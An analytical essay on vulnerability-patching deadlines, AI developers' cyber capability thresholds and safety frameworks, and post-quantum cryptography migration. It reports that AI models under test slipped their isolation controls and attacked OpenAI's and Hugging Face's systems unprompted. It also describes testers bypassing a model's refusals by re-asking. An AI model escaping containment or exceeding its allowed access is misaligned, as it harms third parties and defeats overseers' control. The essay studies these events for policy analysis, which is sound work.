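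If a listed flaw gives an attacker only partial control and can't be exploited automatically, both systems have 14 days, so the mistake does no harm. But before the listing, the public server would have had 60 days, while the internal program could have waited until its next major upgrade. Frameworks that reuse the question should cover whether an attacker's data can reach the vulnerable component, as well as whether an attacker can connect to the system. Whether the data can reach the component is harder to check automatically, which may be why CISA chose the simpler wording.

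In both cases, the KEV countdown started late. The PHP deadline came three days after the listing but eight days after the fix, and attackers had been trying to exploit the flaws throughout. The grid can prevent this delay because an exposed, automatable flaw that gives total control has a three-day deadline even if it isn't listed. But somebody has to judge quickly whether attackers can automate the exploit, ideally on the day the fix comes out.

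### Can defenders keep up?

When CISA officials Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring introduced the directive, they cited Verizon's annual report on data breaches. According to CyberScoop, the report found that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, about 14 times the directive's shortest limit.

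These figures cover organisations in general, so they don't measure how fast federal agencies patch. "Fully" is also a strict standard, because a company that patches 99 of its 100 servers has not fully fixed the flaw. Still, one unpatched server can be enough for an attacker, and the figures are getting worse while deadlines are getting shorter. Federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks before the directive.

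CISA argues that agencies can fix a few urgent flaws faster if they take longer over the rest. It tested this idea on the flaws at one large, unnamed civilian agency. Only 1 percent needed a fix within three days, and more than 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade.

The test supports CISA's argument about the number of flaws, but it is much weaker evidence about the amount of work. The two PHP bugs would add only two to such a count, yet PHP is hidden inside many other products, and an agency has to find them all and often wait for a supplier's fix. Results from one agency may also not be typical. The 1 percent will grow if AI helps attackers exploit more flaws or automate attacks that used to need an expert.

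Beardsley welcomed the clearer rules but was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline today. He also expects such deadlines to be frequent. This is compatible with CISA's 1 percent figure, because even a small share of a very large number of flaws could mean an emergency every week. According to ExecutiveGov, he warned that overly aggressive deadlines can overwhelm IT teams and make them worse at setting priorities.

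Butera told reporters that CISA had discussed the new time limits with a few agencies beforehand and had chosen three days over 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet that deadline. Agencies also had 180 days to prepare. This is a fair defence of the three-day limit, but CISA can't tell from a few consultations what the slowest agencies will manage. The PHP deadline was an early trial. Ramy Rahman of the security company ArmorCode told ITPro that agencies could meet it "with the right resources", and that the biggest difficulty would be old versions of PHP and the applications that depend on them.

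Compliance figures would settle more of this debate than further argument. Each year CISA must report on agencies' compliance to the homeland security secretary, the White House budget director and the national cyber director. Publishing that report would help other organisations judge whether a three-day deadline is realistic before they copy the rule, and would give CISA's yearly review a public basis for changing the deadlines.

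### Missing answers

A rule that depends on outside data also fails when the data are missing. In its directive, CISA promises answers to its three questions for every publicly identified flaw. But in June, Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* counted ratings for only 45.8 percent of them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells ratings to fill this gap and so benefits from pointing it out. Even so, an agency without a rating has to judge automation and impact itself, so two agencies could get different deadlines for the same flaw.

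Organisations that adopt the grid need to decide in advance how to treat a blank. Treating it as "no" would give the longest deadlines to unrated flaws, and new flaws are probably the most likely to be unrated. Too many emergencies would result if every blank counted as "yes". A reasonable compromise is to assume "yes" for exposed systems until somebody has checked, and to allow more time for internal ones.

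They also need to specify when the clock starts and what happens if an answer changes before the deadline. Suppose a flaw has a 14-day deadline and enters the KEV catalogue on day 12, which shortens the limit to three days. Counting from the original date would make the organisation immediately nine days late, while restarting the clock would move the deadline to day 15, a day later than before. The sensible rule is to use the earlier of the old deadline and three days from the change.

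### Guidance in Britain and India

Garrity told CyberScoop that Directive 26-04 joined similar guidance from India and the United Kingdom, and saw this as a sign of growing momentum towards prioritising exploited flaws. In the PHP case, both CISA and Britain's NCSC advised organisations that couldn't patch immediately to take the affected systems offline, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* and ExecutiveGov. The NCSC used slightly softer wording, asking organisations to "consider" it.

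By December, the NCSC was asking for a faster response than any of the limits in CISA's directive, with Peter Haigh calling for action "within hours, not days". This is only advice, whereas US agencies have to obey the directive. An organisation can follow both by disconnecting the system or blocking the attack in the first few hours, then applying the permanent fix within three days.

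## Tying safeguards to capability thresholds

AI developers make conditional commitments about their own models, much as CISA makes conditional rules about software flaws. A developer promises that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, specific safeguards will be in place before the company releases the model or, at higher levels, before it continues development. The wording of the commitment can stay the same as models improve, because the stronger safeguards become due when tests show that a model has reached the threshold.

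When METR compared frameworks of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had published one. These frameworks also matter to people who maintain security guidance for other organisations. When a developer announces that a model has crossed a cyber threshold, attackers may soon have similar abilities, so maintainers have a reason to review claims written before the announcement.

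### From threat scenario to decision

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of six members of the industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A commitment starts with a threat scenario, which describes the attacker, the weakness, the steps of the attack and the damage. The aim is to find the step where help from AI would make the most difference. Suppose a criminal group writes good phishing emails but gets stuck after taking over the first computer. Helping the group move through the network could make its attacks far more damaging, while helping it write more emails would add little.

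The developer then needs a threshold it can detect. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to hacking ability. A maximum acceptable risk would be closer to what people care about, but risk is very difficult to estimate reliably. Most developers compromise by choosing a level of capability. Almost all the cyber thresholds describe a model that can either help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or carry out a whole attack without human help.

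The wording of these thresholds leaves a lot of room for judgement. The Forum notes that developers have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help or "best practice" protection. One of Meta's thresholds is the automated takeover of a company-sized network with best-practice protection, such as full patching. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network in every run, but that network lacked the latest security updates. If a Meta model did the same, Meta could argue either way about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

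The two kinds of ability also need different tests. A cyber range can show whether a model completes an attack alone. To measure how much a model helps beginners, testers need a controlled trial in which one group uses the model, another uses only a search engine, and both attempt the same tasks. The Forum recommends basing decisions on the combined evidence from several tests, though it says nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

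Because models improve between tests, a developer also needs a safety margin. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR wrote to illustrate legal requirements and does not recommend as it stands, sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. The framework requires a full risk assessment of the developer's most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, between assessments. The developer should therefore have the safeguards ready once the horizon reaches 8/2.4, or about 3.3 hours. With assessments every three months, the developer could wait until about 5.1 hours. Even the larger margin might have been too small in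 spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview performed far above the trend.

A developer can also assume that its next model will cross the threshold. OpenAI did this in December 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's models had improved on a set of hacking exercises, from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as having "High" cyber capability.

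Safeguards can change the model, for instance by training it to refuse harmful requests, or add protection around it, such as monitoring and checks on who may use it. METR's example requires strong protection against theft before a developer builds a model that reaches the threshold. It also requires identity checks before customers get the model's advanced hacking abilities.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI each judge their own evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, make the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the process.

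### Three developers' cyber thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research. The Forum lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, but took it from version 2.2, which named cyber operations as a capability to investigate and set no fixed safeguards for them. The Forum published its report on 13 February 2026, and the entry became outdated when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 on 24 February.

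Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's AI law. Anyone who reads only its better-known policy could wrongly conclude that the company has no framework for this risk.

Under the main policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also separately analyses any new model that is significantly more capable than those already covered. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

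OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model is "High" if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations. It is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a broad goal. OpenAI tests models during development and before each release that the framework covers, so the timing depends on releases rather than a fixed schedule. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to adopt them.

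Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model crosses the threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company sets alert levels below its thresholds so that a test can give a warning before a model crosses one. It also writes and amends the framework itself. The threshold doesn't define "enough" or "severe" numerically, so outsiders would struggle to show that a model had crossed it if the company disagreed.

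A commentary on OpenAI's 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, similarly criticized the High cyber threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. Less than 17 months after OpenAI published that revision, one of its models reached the Critical threshold.

### What happened when a model reached "Critical"

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in response.

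On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a different model, Astra. In this case, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold but continued smaller-scale training and tests under stricter controls. It restarted a large run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)), 27 days after the first warning.

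This is good evidence that a threshold can affect a company's behaviour. OpenAI did not redefine "Critical" to avoid the label, and it accepted safeguards that were a burden. It estimated that monitoring required about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. These abilities were substantial enough that, in expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

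The safeguards are a weaker point. OpenAI had left the Critical standard blank in 2025, so it had to write the requirements, test them and judge them sufficient while a finished model was waiting for release. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into harmful cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 percent would still have to get past further layers of protection, but the framework had never specified what refusal rate would be enough. Smaller-scale training during the wait may also have conflicted with the instruction to halt.

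Critical was the highest level, so no cyber threshold remained above Astra. METR's example avoids this problem by always including at least one level beyond the developer's current models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its framework, which gives it a chance to add such a level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new steps the company had taken by November, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI had also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet the company's standards.

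### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A looser rule could therefore be in force for a month before the public learns of it. Anthropic's policy is stricter on this point and requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

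The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. They record each change and the reason for it, and give the EU's AI Office the updated text within five business days. The six-month risk assessments in METR's example also reflect the code. A developer can skip one if the model and its uses haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

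New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois goes further on outside checks, requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

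These laws have led some developers to split their commitments between two documents. Like Anthropic, OpenAI wrote a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the voluntary Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the same legal limits on computing power. The legal duty to explain changes probably applies mainly to the compliance documents, so a company could loosen its voluntary framework without having to explain why. Anyone following a developer's commitments therefore needs to track both documents.

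SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer fails to follow its own framework. The fines make developers' promises more credible, but also give them a reason to promise less. The laws can also become outdated. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that a government agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover.

### Can developers lower the bar?

The main objection to voluntary thresholds is that a company can change its own threshold just before a model crosses it. The following selection of revisions is incomplete but gives some idea of how often developers loosen their commitments.

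| Revision | Reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: test every six months, not every three | Rushed tests were of lower quality | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025: autonomous action and self-replication no longer have their own thresholds | The threat scenarios were not mature enough | Looser |
| Anthropic, May 2025: one security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The threats at that level did not require it | Looser |
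| Google DeepMind, September 2025: the cyber threshold no longer refers to a tenfold cut in an attack's cost | To focus on the most critical threats | Unclear |
| Anthropic, February 2026: some safeguards now depend on what competitors do; regular Risk Reports added | One company cannot keep the overall risk low | Looser on safeguards, tighter on reporting |
| Anthropic, April 2026: the Trust can request outside reviews | None in the change record | Tighter |
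| Anthropic, July 2026: steady AI progress does not cross the research threshold, even if AI is sustaining it | The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration | Looser, or a clarification |

The May 2025 change fits the objection well. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the third level in its system of safeguards. Eight days later, it applied ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The reason for the change was plausible, because the main danger at that level came from many users getting around the model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. But Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion months earlier.

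The timing of the February 2026 rewrite raises a similar question. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the policy's lower threshold for automated research, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, Anthropic published version 3.0, which raised the research threshold. A model now crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI probably helps to double the pace of progress. Anthropic kept much of the work tied to the lower threshold, including explaining the risks of models pursuing goals of their own, which it still does in its Risk Reports.

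Version 3.0 also narrowed Anthropic's commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now promises to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument, although Anthropic acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen. OpenAI made a related exception in 2025. It may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

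Defenders of these frameworks can point to the published change records. Without them, outsiders could not easily tell that a company had loosened a commitment, though the records cannot stop it from doing so. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, and summarizes most of the changes. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. The company also keeps the original wording of completed safety goals. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves a goal for testing the company's own safeguards, with its target date of January 2027 and its completion in October 2026.

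Readers can better judge a change to a framework when the developer states its reasons. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six after finishing one round of tests three days late. It explained that the shorter interval left teams too little time to improve their methods, and some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. A good test every six months may well be better than a poor one every three, but a three-day delay does not by itself justify adding three months, and the longer interval needs a larger safety margin. In the same revision, Anthropic removed a margin based on a sixfold increase in computing power because it could not reliably predict how large a margin it needed.

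An outside audit may be the strongest reply, but that depends on what the auditor is allowed to question. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but the reviewer does not judge whether the results are safe. A full outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. When Anthropic redefined that threshold in April and July 2026, it also changed when this review is required. The Trust can request a review at any time, which partly makes up for this. The Illinois audits may help too, but if auditors check only whether a company has followed its own framework, a company can weaken its framework and still pass.

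Freezing the frameworks would be worse, because Anthropic found that detailed testing methods went out of date as research advanced, and a frozen framework would keep requiring them. A better rule would apply a looser version only to models whose testing starts after that version is published. The developer could still correct mistakes in its framework, but it could not loosen the standard for a model after seeing the test results. If a correction were urgent, an outside body could approve an exception and publish its reasons.

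### Limits that companies would share

Companies that fear losing ground to less careful competitors have a reason to agree on common limits. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. The limits could change as people gained confidence in safety methods and as human abilities developed. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the requirements to focus on how well people can monitor a model, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

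The proposed yardstick is perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 64^(1/3), which is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

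Perplexity is attractive because it changes smoothly and models can't reach a maximum score on it, as they can on a hacking test. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare. One reason is that they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a passage a total probability of 1/4,096. If one divides the passage into four tokens and the other into six, their perplexities are 8 and 4, even though they predict it equally well. Measuring perplexity per letter would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data. OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

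Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

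The evidence on cyber capabilities supports Kaplan's criticism. A larger token budget more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon in Lyptus's test. The model was the same, so its perplexity on a fixed text would not have changed. Pachocki also accepts that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests. For cyber risk, OpenAI would have to rely mostly on those other tests.

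Shared limits would at least stop one company from relaxing them alone. The companies could still agree to raise a limit when it became inconvenient for all of them, and OpenAI has left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

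## Acting on weaknesses before the research is published

The owner of a security framework sometimes has to act on research that almost nobody outside a few companies and governments has seen. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish their methods.

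Cryptography uses mathematical methods, called algorithms, to keep data private and to prove who sent it. Two computers that have never been in contact usually use public-key algorithms to agree on a secret key. Other public-key algorithms produce digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update came from its manufacturer. Public-key algorithms rely on mathematical problems that seem too hard for an attacker to solve. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind the most common ones, although nobody is known to have built such a machine. NIST has therefore standardised post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but uses different mathematics.

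### What is public and what is secret

The companies found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so even perfectly written software can have them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. The statement doesn't name the algorithms, give exact discovery dates, estimate what an attack would cost, or specify whether both companies found the same weaknesses.

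The companies told the US government first. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. These systems handle intelligence, weapons and classified information. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director published a separate statement for everyone else the same day. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies confirmed the discoveries affect cryptography now in use but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

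The NSA also called the discoveries "a significant threat", as quoted in LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. Both descriptions can be right, because a serious weakness may still be hard to exploit today. Denying an "immediate and widespread" threat doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few valuable targets, so a framework should quote the phrase exactly and not shorten the statement to "no threat".

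Britain confirmed the discovery a day later. Smout reports in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called it new and "valid" and said it related to algorithms currently in use, but gave no specifics. He added that 70 percent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection and that people should not worry about their bank accounts.

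The advice was harder to follow because, on 30 November, Anthropic had published papers on how a quantum computer might attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards that everyone was being urged to adopt. The joint statement describes the secret weaknesses as unrelated to these papers. Outsiders could also assess the published attack. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, IBM's Vadim Lyubashevsky explains that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far fewer than the attack needs. Daniele Micciancio of UC San Diego pointed out that organisations that stopped migrating would be left with older methods that a quantum computer could break much more easily, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*.

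### Moving a deadline without the details

A framework's owner can't write a detection rule for an attack nobody has described, or estimate its severity. But the remedy was public before the attack was discovered, so the owner can still reconsider the deadline for applying it.

| Who | Target for post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, for their own systems | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
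| US national security systems | All new purchases from 1 January 2027 |
| US civilian agencies | Key agreement on priority systems by 2030, signatures on those systems in 2031, everything else by 2035 |
| British organisations | Plan by 2028, highest priorities by 2031, everything by 2035 |

The civilian dates come from *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a June memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Free Press Journal reports that an executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but the memorandum implementing that order still gives lower-priority systems until 2035.

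Only the companies have announced new dates since the discoveries. They know what they found, and they brought their own migration forward by several years at their own expense, which is better evidence of urgency than anything in a press statement. But they are also attractive targets and have plenty of engineers, so their date would be unrealistic for a hospital with 20-year-old equipment. Whitehouse considers the British timetable sufficient and will keep it under review. Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the opposition, called the 2031 date "too long", and nobody without access to the findings can settle this disagreement.

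The owner can set different dates for different systems. The NSA advises starting with changes that organisations can make quickly on many systems, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*. One example is updating web servers to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, with post-quantum settings turned on. The owner could set a date of mid-2027 for this update wherever suppliers support it and keep a later date for machines that need new hardware.

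How long the data must stay secret matters too. The NSA warns that attackers are already recording encrypted data to read once they can break the encryption. Suppose an organisation takes three years, until the end of 2029, to convert a connection carrying records that must stay secret for ten years. The last records sent under the old method would have to resist attack until the end of 2039. Signatures are usually less urgent, because someone who learns to forge them in 2035 can't use that ability to break into a system in 2027. The exception is a device that checks its own software with a signature algorithm built into the hardware. It may still be in use in 2035, so the NSA wants buyers to insist on quantum-resistant signatures now.

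The entry in the framework could read: "In December 2026, two AI developers reported mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now in use. US and British agencies confirmed this. The algorithms and the resources needed for an attack are not public." The owner should review the entry when somebody publishes details, when the NCSC changes its timetable, or after three months, whichever comes first.

### How cryptographic agility works

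Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace encryption methods in running systems without rebuilding them. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a NIST white paper updated in June 2026, describes past transitions that show why an organisation needs this ability before a method fails. NIST standardised the encryption method AES in 2001 but did not disallow its predecessor, Triple DES, until 2024. Researchers found in 2005 that SHA-1, a method for creating short fingerprints of data, was weaker than intended, and NIST currently plans to abandon it completely by the end of 2030.

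The work starts with an inventory, because an organisation can't replace algorithms it doesn't know it is using. OMB recommends automated tools that scan program code, lists of software components and network traffic, then combine the results in a cryptographic bill of materials. CycloneDX's *Cryptographic Protocol* describes a standard format for such a list. The security company Encryption Consulting proposes twelve fields for each entry, which are filled in here for an imaginary hospital. The example algorithms come from OMB's list of methods to replace and are not a guess about the secret findings.

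| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | Patient portal |
| Owner | Head of digital services |
| Algorithm | ECDH for agreeing on keys, ECDSA for signatures |
| Key size | 256 bits for both |
| Protocol | TLS 1.3 |
| Certificate | Expires 14 March 2027 |
| Library | OpenSSL 3.5 |
| Data lifetime | 30 years |
| Exposure | Open to the internet |
| Vendor | Supplier of the portal's web servers |
| Replacement path | Add ML-KEM through a settings change; change signatures when the certificate issuer supports ML-DSA |
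| Migration status | Test due in January 2027 |

The portal belongs near the top of the hospital's list because it is open to the internet, its data must stay secret for 30 years, and the first change needs only new settings. For an infusion pump with its algorithm fixed in a chip, the inventory might list "replace the device" as the replacement path, which makes it a purchasing problem. If somebody later names an affected algorithm, the hospital can search one column of the inventory and know within minutes which systems use it.

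Replacing an encryption algorithm is much easier if programs don't contain the cryptography. In the design that Barker and colleagues describe, an application asks a separate library to encrypt something, and an administrator's policy determines which algorithms the library may use. Changing the policy changes the algorithm for every application that uses the library. An organisation can put a gateway that handles encryption in front of old systems that nobody can safely modify.

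Before switching, the organisation needs to test the new method with its oldest equipment. An ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 bytes for an RSA signature of roughly the same strength, so a program that reserves 500 bytes for a signature would fail. The tests should also include a downgrade attack, in which an attacker interferes with the start of a connection so that both sides agree to use an old, weak algorithm.

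The switch itself can happen in stages, because two computers can use an old and a new method together. In TLS 1.3, this hybrid arrangement works as follows:

1. The visitor's browser sends the material for both a traditional key exchange and a post-quantum one.
2. The server answers with its own material for both.
3. Each side calculates two shared secrets, *s*₁ from the traditional method and *s*₂ from the post-quantum one.
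4. Each side feeds both secrets into a function that produces the key for the session.

An attacker generally has to recover both secrets to get the key, so if one method is broken, the connection is still as strong as the other. This is useful now because the companies have found undisclosed weaknesses in some current methods, and Anthropic has become somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind two of the new ones. OMB is cautious about hybrids, partly because they add complexity, and calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". An organisation may also have to migrate a second time to drop the traditional method.

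Administrators can offer the hybrid method first, measure how many connections use it, make it the default, and finally refuse connections that don't support it. If details of a serious attack came out halfway through, they could turn off the old method that day, but anyone with older software would lose access.

Removing the old method is often the slowest step, because server operators worry about cutting off customers. While servers still accept it, a downgrade attack may work. Barker and colleagues describe a useful compromise for stored data. The policy forbids encrypting anything new with Triple DES but still allows decrypting old files. The organisation can then re-encrypt them gradually, although this does not protect copies that an attacker has already taken.

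Agility also adds security risks, since every additional algorithm and setting can be attacked or misconfigured. Barker and colleagues therefore recommend avoiding unnecessary options and removing unused ones. Agility also can't make the work quick everywhere. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, Whitehouse compares the task to fixing the Y2K bug, which required organisations worldwide to update systems before 2000. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish in mid-2027, when US civilian agencies will still be in the first phase of OMB's schedule, which is mostly planning and inventory.

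### Project Glasswing

Developers can also give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It made Claude Mythos Preview available to partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but not to the public. These organisations could use the model to find flaws in their own products and in widely used open-source software.

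In its announcement, Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, was 16 years old. Maintainers had fixed both by then, but they had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws found so far. Finding flaws had become much faster than checking and repairing them, so early access to a model helps only if maintainers have time to act on its reports.

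OpenAI followed the same approach in staging access to Astra. An open letter in August, covered in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), used the phrase "defenders' window" for the time defenders have to repair old weaknesses before attacks become more frequent and complicated.

### How long the window stays open

The time to act shrinks when abilities similar to those of frontier models appear in open models, which anyone can download, modify and run without supervision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

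AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about equally well, then counted the months between their releases. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with the same token limit per attempt as in its time-horizon estimates. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The upper end of the estimate is less certain because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

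If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have caught up with it between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because it had not yet seen whether open models could repeat the large improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The delay could also be shorter than AISI measured, because AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance in its tests. Attackers may also gain use of a closed model sooner through stolen or resold access.

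Attackers may be able to make many more attempts when open models catch up, because these models are cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Safeguards did little to stop the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

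Four to seven months is long enough to repair many software flaws, given the 43-day median in Verizon's data, but much too short for most organisations to replace their cryptography. AISI's estimate also can't be used to predict when someone else will discover the secret weaknesses. It measures hacking skills rather than mathematical research, and it starts from a model's public release, whereas unreleased models found these weaknesses.

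### The argument over withholding

The main reason to withhold the details is that an attacker could use them long before most defenders could respond. Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw often wait for the patch before publishing. Here the equivalent of the patch is a migration that many organisations don't expect to finish until 2035, and anyone who has recorded encrypted traffic could start applying a published method to it at once.

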